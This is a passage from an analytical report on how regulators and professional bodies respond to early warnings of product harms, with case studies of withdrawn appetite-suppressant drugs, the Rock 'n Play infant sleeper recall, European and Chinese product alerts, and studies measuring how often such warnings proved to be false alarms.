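Aminorex, an appetite suppressant, went on sale in 1962. High blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, an otherwise rare disease, then became much more common. The first report and the first withdrawal both came in 1967. Phenmetrazine, another appetite suppressant, went on sale in 1956. The first report of abuse appeared in 1959, but no country withdrew the drug until 1982.

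The groups are small, and part of the difference between them is due to the drugs' ages. Going by the review's launch dates, the typical abused drug came out in 1959 and the typical heart-damaging one in 1969, and older drugs had longer delays whatever the side effect. Responses to heart damage were sometimes slow too. The first cases of heart valve disease linked to benfluorex, a French drug for overweight people with diabetes, appeared in 2003, but the drug stayed on sale until 2009. At least 1,300 deaths in France have been attributed to it.

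Onakpoya and colleagues give a median action delay of 11 years for weight-loss drugs as a group. The median calculated from the dates they list for individual drugs is only four years, which is the better figure.

Counting the first withdrawal anywhere can also make the response look faster than it was for most patients. Sibutramine has an action delay of zero in the list because Italy temporarily suspended it in 2002, the year reports of serious heart problems appeared. It stayed on sale in the rest of Europe and the United States until 2010. Of the 462 medicines in the main review, 39% left the market in only one country and 9% left it worldwide.

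A more serious limit is that all three samples leave out every drug that stayed on sale despite a known harm. The medians therefore show how long withdrawal took when it happened, but not how long a response to a newly reported side effect usually takes. The samples also overlap because the same team drew them from many of the same records, so their results are not three independent confirmations.

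### How recalls and safety rules work in the United States

A recall deals with products that people have already bought. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) usually negotiates recalls, but it can order one for a product that presents a "substantial product hazard". According to federal regulations reproduced in the Lexaris legal database, an order can require the company to notify the public and to repair or replace the product or refund its price. CPSC's *Guidelines and Requirements for Mandatory Recall Notices* (2010) sets out what a notice must contain when the commission or a court orders a recall.

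A safety rule instead sets requirements for every product of a given type. The commission publishes a proposal, takes comments from companies and the public, and may revise the proposal before adopting a final rule with a later compliance date. Because the law favours voluntary standards, the process often depends on committees at ASTM International, a private standards organisation. Manufacturers' employees can hold up to half the seats on each committee.

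The commission is also unusually limited in what it can tell the public. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, it must normally give a manufacturer 15 days' notice (30 until 2008) before releasing information that identifies it. CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023) explains that the company can comment, and that the commission must take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair to release. If the commission decides to publish anyway, the company can sue to stop it. Stricter limits apply to what companies report about hazards in their own products. Public Citizen's *CPSC Should Be Allowed to Name Deadly Products* says that in practice companies frequently veto the use of their names.

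The commission can shorten the notice period when public health and safety require it. Without giving notice, it can also repeat reports that consumers have posted on its public database, SaferProducts.gov, as long as it doesn't add its own judgement. For example, it could announce that the database had received 15 reports about a company's lamp, but it would have to give notice before telling people to stop using the lamp.

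The most useful exception covers products that the commission has reasonable cause to believe break a safety rule. In 2026 CPSC named Pvauert infant walkers and told consumers to stop using them immediately because they violated a mandatory standard. A rule that takes years to write can make later responses much faster, because the commission only has to show that a product breaks it.

Consumer groups want Congress to loosen section 6(b). Trade associations argue that easier disclosure would spread inaccurate information and discourage companies from cooperating. The concern about cooperation is serious because the agency relies on companies to report their own hazards. Critics of section 6(b) most often cite the case of an infant sleeper.

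### Nine and a half years for an infant sleeper

Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. When it went on sale in October 2009, paediatricians already advised putting babies to sleep flat on a firm surface. Most of what is publicly known about the company's and the commission's decisions comes from *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a report by staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, who obtained internal documents and interviewed employees.

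| Date | Event | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Rock 'n Play goes on sale | – |
| 2010 | CPSC proposes a five-degree limit for infant sleep products, then exempts inclined sleepers | About 1 year |
| 2011 | Canada bars Fisher-Price from marketing it as a sleeper | About 2 years |
| 2012 | Fisher-Price learns that a 15-week-old baby has died in one | 2 to 3 years |
| May 2015 | ASTM publishes a voluntary standard allowing 30 degrees | 5 years 7 months |
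| February 2018 | CPSC first tells Fisher-Price that it is concerned | 8 years 4 months |
| April 2019 | Recall of 4.7 million sleepers | 9 years 6 months |
| June 2021 | CPSC decides to ban inclined sleepers | 11 years 8 months |
| November 2022 | Deadline to comply with a ban passed by Congress | 13 years 1 month |

The commission's best chance to act came in 2010, when it proposed a five-degree limit on incline that would have ruled out the Rock 'n Play. Fisher-Price objected that the limit would ban products that did not pose the risks it was meant to prevent. The commission exempted inclined sleepers and left them to ASTM, which wrote a voluntary standard. A Fisher-Price engineer led the ASTM committee, and the standard allowed exactly the angle of the company's own product.

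For several years afterwards, the commission had relevant reports but didn't put them together. It knew of deaths and injuries as early as 2012. In early 2018 its staff compiled the data for the commissioners and counted 15 deaths. One employee wrote, "Holy cow! We need to discuss this." Babies sometimes die in their sleep without explanation, so a single death in a sleeper was easier to overlook than 15 involving the same product.

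Another 14 months passed before the recall. The congressional staff blame the secrecy rules and the cost of forcing a recall through a hearing or the courts. That explains only part of the delay, because the notice period is just 15 days and can be shorter in an emergency. The commission also lacked research on whether the angle itself was dangerous, so it hired a medical expert, who concluded that inclined sleepers were unsafe.

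In early 2019 the commission accidentally sent data on the deaths to the magazine Consumer Reports, which told the commission and Fisher-Price that it would publish the data. Fisher-Price decided on a recall within days, though the documents show that neither the company nor the commission had been planning one. The congressional staff think that without the mistake the sleeper might still have been on sale in 2021, but the expert's findings would probably have led to some action before then. In its *Written Comments on Information Disclosure Under Section 6b of the CPSA* (2023), Consumer Reports credits its own article with making the danger public.

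This case shows how measuring action delay from the first published report can mislead. If the magazine's article was the first public account of the deaths, the action delay was only a few days, one of the shortest on record. But both the company and the commission knew of a problem in 2012, and the delay from then was between six and seven years. When the law keeps early reports secret, it is fairer to count from the date the institution learned of the harm.

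The number of known deaths kept rising after the recall. The recall notice mentioned more than 30, congressional staff counted more than 50 in 2021, and the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Submits Comments to U.S. CPSC on Section 6b* (2023) cites a New York Times report of 100 in January 2023. Some of the increase probably reflects older deaths not previously linked to the product, but recalled sleepers also stayed in people's homes. By March 2023 Fisher-Price had dealt with about 465,000, less than 10% of the total, including unsold stock, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2023). Parents may have thrown away many others, but a recall date clearly doesn't mark the end of exposure.

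The ban took much longer than the recall. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on CPSC's Decision* (2021) welcomed the commission's June 2021 decision. Congress passed its own ban in 2022 and gave manufacturers 180 days to comply (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2022). That deadline fell three years and seven months after the recall.

### The commission in late 2026

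The commission has a quorum again, but it is unclear whether it now responds faster or slower than it did to the sleeper. In October, CPSC announced that its inspector general had credited acting chairman Peter Feldman with progress on longstanding management problems, but management and accountability may improve without making recalls any faster. Former employees fear that more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*.

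The commission is also trying to change how it collects injury data. For decades, hospitals have voluntarily sent it reports of product injuries without patients' names. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) on September 3, lawmakers objected that the commission was now pressing large hospital systems to provide identifiable records of every emergency visit. The request covers about 10,000 conditions, including reactions to vaccines, which are outside the commission's jurisdiction.

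More complete records could help the commission notice patterns sooner and trace the people affected. But the lawmakers point out that the main reason for needing a patient's name is to do a follow-up investigation, and fewer than 1% of cases in the existing system lead to one. The plan could also backfire if hospitals that distrust it stop taking part. And more data would not have been enough in the case of the sleeper, because the commission had not added up the reports of deaths it already had.

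### European alerts and Chinese magnets

European countries share warnings about dangerous products other than food and medicines through a rapid alert system called RAPEX. Vincze, Al Dahouk and Dieckmann (2019), in *Microbiological Safety of Non-Food Products*, examined its alerts from 2005 to 2017 about germs in products such as soap bubbles, cosmetics and tattoo inks. For the 209 alerts with dates they could compare, the median delay between the laboratory report and the alert was 8 weeks and the average was 11.6 weeks, with a range from a few days to 82 weeks.

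These delays are much shorter than those for medicines, partly because they are measured from when a laboratory found the problem. They leave out the time when a contaminated product was on sale and nobody had tested it. Most of the alerts also concerned products that exceeded a fixed limit on bacteria and fungi, so officials didn't have to prove that anyone had fallen ill.

Even so, 8 weeks is slow for a system that is meant to be rapid and only has to pass on a result. Vincze and colleagues could not tell whether countries had taken the products off sale before sending the alerts, because the system doesn't record the dates of those measures. After an alert, other countries reported measures of their own for only 20% of the contaminated products. The system also covers many other hazards, such as choking and electric shocks, and the delays for those may be different.

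The response to small magnets in China took far longer. If a child swallows several magnetic beads, the beads can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and injure it. Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an Internet-based Product-related Child Injury Textual Data Platform*, built a system that collects Chinese news and social media stories about children injured by products. They compared the first stories about two new products with the first research papers and the first official recalls.

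| Product | First media story | First research paper | First official recall | Story to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic beads | September 14, 2015 | November 25, 2016 | December 18, 2020 | 5 years 3 months |
| Self-balancing scooters | July 3, 2016 | February 25, 2017 | August 2, 2019 | 3 years 1 month |

Most of the delay in both cases came after researchers had published on the danger. For the beads, four years passed between the first paper and the recall. Xiao and colleagues argue that the government could have investigated in 2015, when their system found ten more cases in the two months after the first story. But they chose these two products to demonstrate the system, so the delays may be longer than usual. Magnets also remain a problem in countries that already have rules. CPSC's *GBYMIUY Recalls Magnetic Stick Figure Toy Sets* covers an American recall of toys that violated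 a mandatory standard.

It is less certain that the Chinese system would have raised an alarm in 2015. The system did not start collecting stories as they appeared until November 18, 2020, a month before the magnet recall. Its earlier cases come from a search of old stories, made when the danger of magnets was already known. On average, the system holds about 420 stories for every two months, covering every kind of product. Ten cases involving one new toy might well have stood out, but only if someone had been counting stories by product at the time.

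## What made responses fast or slow

In the five main cases, officials responded between 36 days and 36 years after the first published report of harm. The kind of harm accounts for much of that difference. Officials moved quickly on a sudden, unusual injury and slowly on problems that grew out of people's habits, even when a government survey counted the users every year.

| Case | Detection delay | Action delay | Strongest response |
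|---|---|---|---|
| Video gaming | About 10 years | 30 years to a provisional diagnosis, 36 to WHO's formal one | Legal limits on children's playing time in China |
| Social media | At most 7 years from Facebook's launch | About 12 years to the US advisories | Australia's age limit; Meta's settlement with US states |
| Youth vaping | About 2 years | 7 years to a federal rule, 9 to the Surgeon General's advisory | Federal rule requiring companies to justify each product |
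| Vaping lung injury | Months, if the additive was new | 36 days to a national advisory | Health advisory, alongside police action |
| Withdrawn medicines launched after 1960 | Median of 4 years | Median of 3 years to the first withdrawal | Withdrawal, by definition |

The action delays are not strictly comparable, because an advisory is much easier to issue than a withdrawal, and the medicines row covers only withdrawals. The youth vaping delay starts with the FDA's July 2009 warning, which was partly a prediction. Starting from the CDC's 2013 report on rising teenage use would shorten the delay before the advisory to about five years.

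### The kind of harm

Of the factors in the table, the distinctiveness of a harm best explains the action delays. A hospital in Wisconsin was alarmed by just a handful of otherwise healthy teenagers with failing lungs. But depression and poor sleep are common among teenagers who never play games or use social media, so no single case could show that either product was responsible. Medicines vary in the same way. Aminorex was first withdrawn in the same year that it was first reported to cause a rare lung disease.

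Youth vaping is an exception, because officials raised the alarm within about two years although no distinctive illness had appeared. They already knew nicotine was addictive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, argues that new technologies often carry familiar risks. A familiar ingredient can therefore make up for a lack of striking cases, at least in detecting harm.

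The time a harm takes to appear also affects detection. The contaminated cartridges made people ill within months, whereas problem gaming normally has to last a year before it counts as a disorder. Onakpoya and colleagues found that for 31% of the withdrawn medicines launched after 1960, at least five years passed before anyone published a report of side effects. But professional bodies can be slow to respond even when harm appears quickly. Bullying and sexual approaches on social media hurt children immediately, yet the main American advisories came 12 years after paediatricians described some of these dangers.

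### Data, reporting and names

Good measurement of exposure did not make officials act sooner. Youth vaping had the best exposure data of the five cases, from a national survey, but one of the slower responses. The response to the lung injury was the fastest, even though patients hid their use of illegal cannabis products, which made the exposure data some of the worst. Measurement matters more when the dispute is about a small average effect. For example, teenagers' inaccurate estimates of their own screen time badly weakened research on social media.

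A channel for reporting harm seems to help, but its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else a well-funded regulator has. Doctors can report suspected side effects to drug regulators, though they often don't. State officials learned of the lung injury through telephone calls between people who knew each other. The most useful comparison is between Africa and Europe. Excluding drugs withdrawn worldwide, Onakpoya and colleagues counted 63 medicines withdrawn in Africa, which has 54 countries, and 309 in Europe, which has 50. Delays were also usually longer in Africa, where WHO had found that only 4% of countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring side effects.

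A drug's side effects are similar across countries, so differences between institutions probably explain part of this gap. However, some of the drugs may never have been sold in African countries. WHO also found that 39% of those countries lacked adequate regulatory capacity of any kind, so better reporting alone might not have led to more withdrawals.

The social media case fits well with the idea that responses are slower when companies control the data. Meta and Snap had users' reports of bullying, sexual approaches and blackmail, and outsiders learned of them mainly through leaks and lawsuits. In the lung injury outbreak, hospitals had the patients and public laboratories could test the cartridges. Gaming is a mixed case because companies had records of play but clinicians saw the people who came for help. Youth vaping again shows the limits of this explanation, because the government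 collected the main figures itself and was still slow to act on them.

Agreement on a name looks important to how fast professional bodies responded to gaming problems. *School-Related Risk Factors of Internet Use Disorders* lists "video game addiction", "compulsive Internet use" and "pathological Internet use" among the terms researchers have used for overlapping problems. Montag and Elhai (2026) criticise similar confusion over names in *The jingle jangle fallacy in digital well-being research is hindering scientific progress*. The jingle-jangle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, or different because they have different names.

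The CDC defined the vaping-related lung injury within about two months of the first cases, without knowing its cause or having a test for it. Nicotine addiction had a name long before e-cigarettes existed, but that didn't speed up the response to youth vaping. Disagreement about names may also be as much a result of weak evidence as a cause of delay.

### Legal authority

Legal power to act explains the speed of some responses but not others. It fits medicines, where regulators can revoke a licence. It also fits youth vaping, where a court stopped the FDA in 2010 from using the powers it had chosen, and the agency needed more than five years to put a new rule into effect. It doesn't fit the lung injury from vaping, where the response was fast even though CDC could only give advice and the people selling the cartridges were already breaking the law. It also doesn't fit the social media advisories,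 which required no legal power and were still slow.

Legal authority explains the strength of a response better than its speed. No American health body could order Instagram to change, but state prosecutors could sue under consumer law. A federal judge has since approved Meta's $17.1 billion deal with 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

### Collingridge's dilemma

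David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave a more general reason for late responses in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people rarely know about a harm while they can still change the technology to avoid it. In a well-known version of his argument, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

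Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted what mass driving would do to the air. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but by then other technologies had come to depend on the car. Social media followed a similar course. Facebook could have changed easily when it was a website for college students, but by 2023 almost every American teenager used social media.

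The two vaping cases fit the dilemma less well. In 2009 the FDA foresaw the danger of addiction while the market was still small, but it lost the power to act. In 2019 e-cigarettes were well established, yet the lung injury was fairly easy to stop because dealers could leave out one additive.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are quick and cheap to reverse. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that reversibility costs money, and that people who can't foresee a harm can't tell how much to spend on it. Croy also doubts that people are ever completely ignorant of a technology's likely effects. The effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of petrol cars had been in 1908, because people had decades of experience with cars. By the same reasoning, Instagram's designers in 2010 could have learned from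 almost thirty years of reports about compulsive gaming.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the dilemma is real but often less severe than Collingridge thought. Governments allowed millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they started cleaning them up, but they did largely catch up. Regulators have had more trouble with three kinds of risk:

- risks that arise in a newly discovered way
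- risks that depend heavily on how people and societies respond to a technology
- risks from broad, loosely defined capabilities

Gaming, social media and youth vaping are all in the second group, which suggests an eighth explanation. Officials may act more slowly when they can attribute a harm to the user's own behaviour. Evidence from medicines supports this. Drugs that killed people through overdoses stayed on sale much longer after the first reported death than drugs that killed at normal doses, even though overdose deaths are neither slow nor especially hard to notice. The lung injury is a partial exception, because officials moved fast even though most patients had used an illegal drug.

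### Why evidence on digital products arrives late

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and society at Cornell, think that the delay feeds on itself. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that technology has outrun scientists' ability to assess it. The University of Cambridge sets out their argument as a cycle:

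1. Companies release products first and look for harms afterwards. They spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to universities and charities.
2. These outsiders have far less money and can't get the data they need.
3. Good evidence about causes therefore arrives late.
4. Governments struggle to regulate without it, and companies cite the lack of proof when they oppose new rules.
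5. Weak regulation gives companies even less reason to pay for safety research.

Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to fund substantial safety research until they see causal evidence, and declined to pay for the studies that could provide it.

The third step would be a problem even with generous funding. *From Digital Mental Health Interventions to Digital “Addiction”* points out that an antidepressant is still the same drug when a trial of it ends, but users may have left a digital platform by the time a study of it is published. Lack of company data can't explain all of the delay, since the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges needed none.

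The fourth step is true of some governments but not others. Australia passed its age limit for social media while scientists were still arguing about causes. American states sued Meta over what it had told the public, so they did not have to wait for scientists to agree on the average effect of social media.

These lawsuits might weaken the fifth step by making harm expensive. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) also reports $375 million in damages against Meta in New Mexico. The settlement with the states is far larger, but it comes to about $1.7 billion a year at most, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Ortutay and Chan put at $201 billion. The limits on teenagers' use could cost the company more than the payments, so they may be the stronger incentive.

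For medicines, the law interrupts the cycle at the start by requiring companies to test their products before selling them and allowing regulators to demand the results. Even so, the median action delay for medicines is three years, so paying for research earlier would remove only part of the delay.

### How industries have obstructed research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a long history of companies hiding research or weakening its effect. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung damage, because their own workers fell ill, and they kept the findings to themselves. In the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists accurately forecast global warming, but the company did not disclose their forecasts. Other industries paid for sound research that drew attention elsewhere, as when Coca-Cola funded studies linking obesity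 to lack of exercise.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues see similar behaviour at technology companies. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children using its virtual reality headsets, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such evidence. Meta has said any deletions were to protect children's privacy. Academics who joined a data-sharing scheme with the company waited almost two years for the data. After publishing several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. The omission may have been accidental, but it wasted years of outside researchers' work.

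Researchers can also make harms harder to find than benefits by applying different statistical tests. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results that would arise by chance up to 10% of the time if there were no real effect. Studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. One found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, a result that was not significant under the stricter standard but would have passed the looser one. The stricter standard was good practice because the researchers were testing many outcomes at once, but the looser standard for benefits is harder to defend.

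*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, been funded by or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. It found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the 295 disclosed any. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules required the authors to disclose.

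An industry tie does not prove bias, and a single joint paper with a Google employee was enough to count as a tie. But research with ties did focus more on users who share misinformation and less on how platforms work. Papers on mental health, the subject of most official warnings, were no more likely than average to have ties. The count is therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of distorted findings on teenage depression.

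Companies may also try to influence the organisations that parents rely on for warnings. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports a claim by American school districts that TikTok sponsored the National PTA, a parents' and teachers' association, and then boasted internally that the group would "do whatever we want". The quotation comes from the plaintiffs' filing, and TikTok did not immediately respond.

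Obstruction probably explains only a modest part of the delays in the table. Meta's secrecy accounts for perhaps two years of the wait for the American advisories. In youth vaping, importers delayed the FDA by suing it openly. People outside the games industry also opposed the gaming diagnosis.

### How professions slow themselves down

Some of the delay comes from the professions' own timetables. The DSM's fourth and fifth editions were published 19 years apart. If convincing evidence was equally likely to arrive at any point between them, the average wait for the next edition would have been nine and a half years. But the publication schedule can't be the main obstacle now, because the American Psychiatric Association accepts proposals at any time, yet gaming disorder is still only provisional.

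The standard of proof matters more. For most of the medicines that were withdrawn, case reports were the best evidence available, and case reports of gaming problems had appeared by the early 1980s. But committees that approve diagnoses also want proof that a diagnosis is valid and reliable, which takes researchers years to supply, and the committees must then agree. Even a provisional listing for gaming came six years after the American Medical Association referred the question to psychiatrists.

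Professions also disagree about who should define a problem. Musetti and colleagues describe the dispute over gaming as mainly one between clinicians and media psychologists. Clinicians stood to gain a recognised condition to treat, while media psychologists risked having the ordinary behaviour they study redefined as a symptom. But the two groups also see different people, which alone may explain the split. Rivalry doesn't always cause delay. At WHO, addiction experts took up gaming when some specialists in impulse control were doubtful, which probably brought the diagnosis forward.

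An association's duty to warn the public can also conflict with its members' interests. To act on the 2018 letter about persuasive design, the American Psychological Association would have had to criticise its own profession. Revision cycles can't excuse its slow response, because an association can issue an advisory at any time.

### What five cases can show

Five cases are too few to separate seven explanations. Even if each explanation only added a fixed number of years to the delay or subtracted them, we would have to estimate eight numbers (seven effects and a starting value) from five delays, and infinitely many combinations would fit the table exactly. The explanations also overlap. The lung injury was distinctive, appeared quickly and left evidence in public hands, so the fast response to it supports all three explanations equally well.

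The two vaping harms give the cleanest comparison. They involved similar devices in the same country, the same federal agencies were dealing with both in 2019, and both led to a national advisory. The advisory on teenage vaping, counting from CDC's 2013 report, took more than 50 times as long as the one on lung injury. General explanations, such as slow agencies or a lack of interest in vaping, can't account for a difference that large.

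From comparing the lung injury with nicotine addiction, we still can't tell which feature of the injury mattered most. The injury was more unusual and developed faster. Nicotine also came from legal companies that could sue the FDA, while the contaminated cartridges came mostly from illicit dealers who could not. Weight-loss drugs allow a comparison without this last difference, because legal companies sold all of them. The response to addiction was still much slower than the response to heart damage, although the drugs' ages account for part of the gap.

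## How often early warnings were false alarms

A slow response is a failure only if the warning was right, but most lists of delays leave out the warnings that were wrong. Researchers who tried to count false alarms reached very different answers, mainly because they started with different lists of warnings.

### Late lessons from asbestos and CFCs

The best-known collection of neglected warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), for which experts wrote 14 case studies of hazards such as radiation, asbestos and benzene. The agency, which supplies the European Union with environmental information, asked them to date the early warnings, trace what people did with the information and describe the costs. It also asked them to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" instead of with hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important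 for decision-makers, new research shows*.

The first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. More than a century later, the agency still expected many thousands of Europeans to die over the next 50 years from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos dust. The warning about CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came in 1974, and governments agreed to limit them in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. In both cases the harm appears long after the exposure, so people keep falling ill for decades after a ban.

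The agency drew twelve lessons from these histories. The most relevant here are to pay for long-term monitoring, look for gaps in what scientists know, keep regulators independent of interested parties, and avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern. It also thought a lack of political will had delayed action even more than a lack of trusted information.

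The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases such as leaded petrol and the insecticide DDT. In its chapters on past health hazards, the agency found that people had more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that companies were often slow or obstructive. The editors chose the topics with advice from scientists, including members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy for environmental and occupational health.

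Most of the cases in both volumes are what the agency calls "false negatives", meaning that warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. They show the harm that ignoring a correct warning can cause, but not how likely a new warning is to be correct.

### Four false alarms out of 88

The editors knew about this gap and, for the 2001 volume, asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. The 2013 volume therefore includes *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a systematic search by Hansen and Tickner. They collected 88 alleged cases of over-regulation or needless scares, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, and checked each against scientific reviews.

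Hansen and Tickner identified four false alarms. They counted a case only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
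| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites, which may form carcinogens but prevent botulism in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the United States' long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think the mechanism that causes it doesn't operate in humans.

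Hansen and Tickner upheld four of the 88 accusations of false alarm, or under 5%. That figure is not the share of all warnings that were false, because their list was unlikely to include warnings that everyone accepts as correct or mistaken warnings that nobody complained about.

The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for labelling uncertain risks as real. For example, it treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes, and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Cox argues that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the team found so few false alarms.

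Proof of safety is very rare. Hansen and Tickner note that WHO's cancer research agency had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer in humans. If a warning counts as a false alarm only once scientists are confident of safety, most false alarms will stay in the "unsettled" row for a long time.

Counting only cases where a regulator acted is an even bigger problem for judging professional bodies, because their warnings have no legal force. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies then found no link. Most people would call this a harmful false alarm, but it doesn't count under this rule because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other analysts might include public statements and campaigns.

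The share of false alarms depends heavily on the definition. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also mistaken, it would rise to 17%. If the 32 unsettled cases were mistaken too, it would be 53%. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" therefore goes well beyond their evidence. Their stronger finding is that critics often dismiss warnings too early, since Hansen and Tickner judged the risk to be real in 28 of the supposed scares.

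### Warnings collected without knowing the outcome

A better method is to collect warnings from a given period, right or wrong, and then check how many proved correct. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did this with 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher had listed in 1977. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

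Mazur found that true warnings were more likely than false alarms to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, rather than from a government official or campaign group, and to appear when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity didn't distinguish true warnings from false alarms. These patterns are only rough guides, because Rachel Carson warned about DDT as a journalist and citizen.

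Early warnings about medicines provide a larger and less selective sample. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, checked whether other evidence had confirmed, 18 years later, every first report of a suspected drug reaction that four leading medical journals published in 1963. Of the 52 reports, five were deliberate studies, all of them sound, and the other 47 were doctors' accounts of patients.

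Of those 47 accounts, 28 were convincing when they appeared. Some described a patient who collapsed immediately after a dose, or whose symptoms returned when they took the drug again. Others fitted what pharmacologists already knew about the drug, or described the same very rare event in several patients. The remaining 19 lacked such evidence, and only seven had been confirmed by 1981.

One of those seven was a report of a heart attack in a woman taking the contraceptive pill. Researchers first verified the link after seven years, and it was generally accepted only after 13. An agency that ignored every unconvincing report would have missed this link, though if it had acted on all 19 reports, it might have been wrong about 12.

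Four of the 12 unconfirmed reports concerned common problems such as hair loss and miscarriage. More case reports can't settle suspicions about problems this common, so these warnings are as hard to disprove as to prove.

Computers have since made it much easier to generate warnings. Researchers can search a database of suspected side effects for reactions that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) followed up 56 new signals found this way. It found no study that confirmed any of them, and one that counted against a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage. Nobody had examined the rest in detail.

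| Warnings | Number | Confirmed | Mistaken or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur's public controversies, 1948–1971 | 31 | 18 (58%) | 13 (42%) |
| Venning's accounts of patients, 1963 | 47 | 35 (74%) | 12 (26%) |
| Those that Venning found unconvincing | 19 | 7 (37%) | 12 (63%) |
| Loke and colleagues' database signals, 2017–2021 | 56 | 0 | 56 (100%) |

Some of the 56 signals in the last row may have been real. Loke and colleagues searched for confirmation only two to six years after publication, and few researchers seem to have tried to confirm the signals. But a researcher can quickly run hundreds of comparisons, and some will look alarming by chance. A search through records of chatbot conversations or emergency visits could easily produce signals faster than anyone can check them.

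### Recurring fears about new media

We can learn little from these samples about media and entertainment, where warnings have a poor reputation. The psychologist Amy Orben, who later wrote with Matias about the slowness of research on digital harms, compared worries about smartphones with earlier ones about novels and radio. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context*, some people in the 18th century feared that "reading addiction" would lead young people to act out the dangerous behaviour in books. By the early 20th century, people complained that radio kept children from reading. Comics, television and video games later caused similar alarm.

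Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a repeating process, named after the figure in Greek myth who must push a rock uphill forever:

1. A new technology becomes popular with young people, and adults worry about it.
2. Psychologists come under pressure to investigate and reassure the public.
3. They have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they can't build on research about the previous technology and start almost from nothing.
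4. Their results come too late to help policymakers much, and by then the public has a newer technology to worry about.

*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study, adds a possible reason for the first step. People with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. Adults may therefore fear a new medium partly because it is unfamiliar, and stop worrying once they have used it.

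This history is a good reason to be cautious about claims that a new medium is ruining a generation, but it doesn't show that the earlier warnings were false. People stopped worrying about radio because they got used to it, which doesn't mean it was harmless. Most of these fears would belong in Hansen and Tickner's "unsettled" row. A history of panics also has its own selection problem, because people tend to remember a fear that proved correct as a discovery rather than a panic.

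Orben doesn't recommend ignoring such concerns. She argues that the cycle wastes research money and delays policies that could make technologies more beneficial. A professional body could therefore be too quick to express alarm about a product and still be too slow to give useful advice about it.

### How the psychologists revised their warning on violent games

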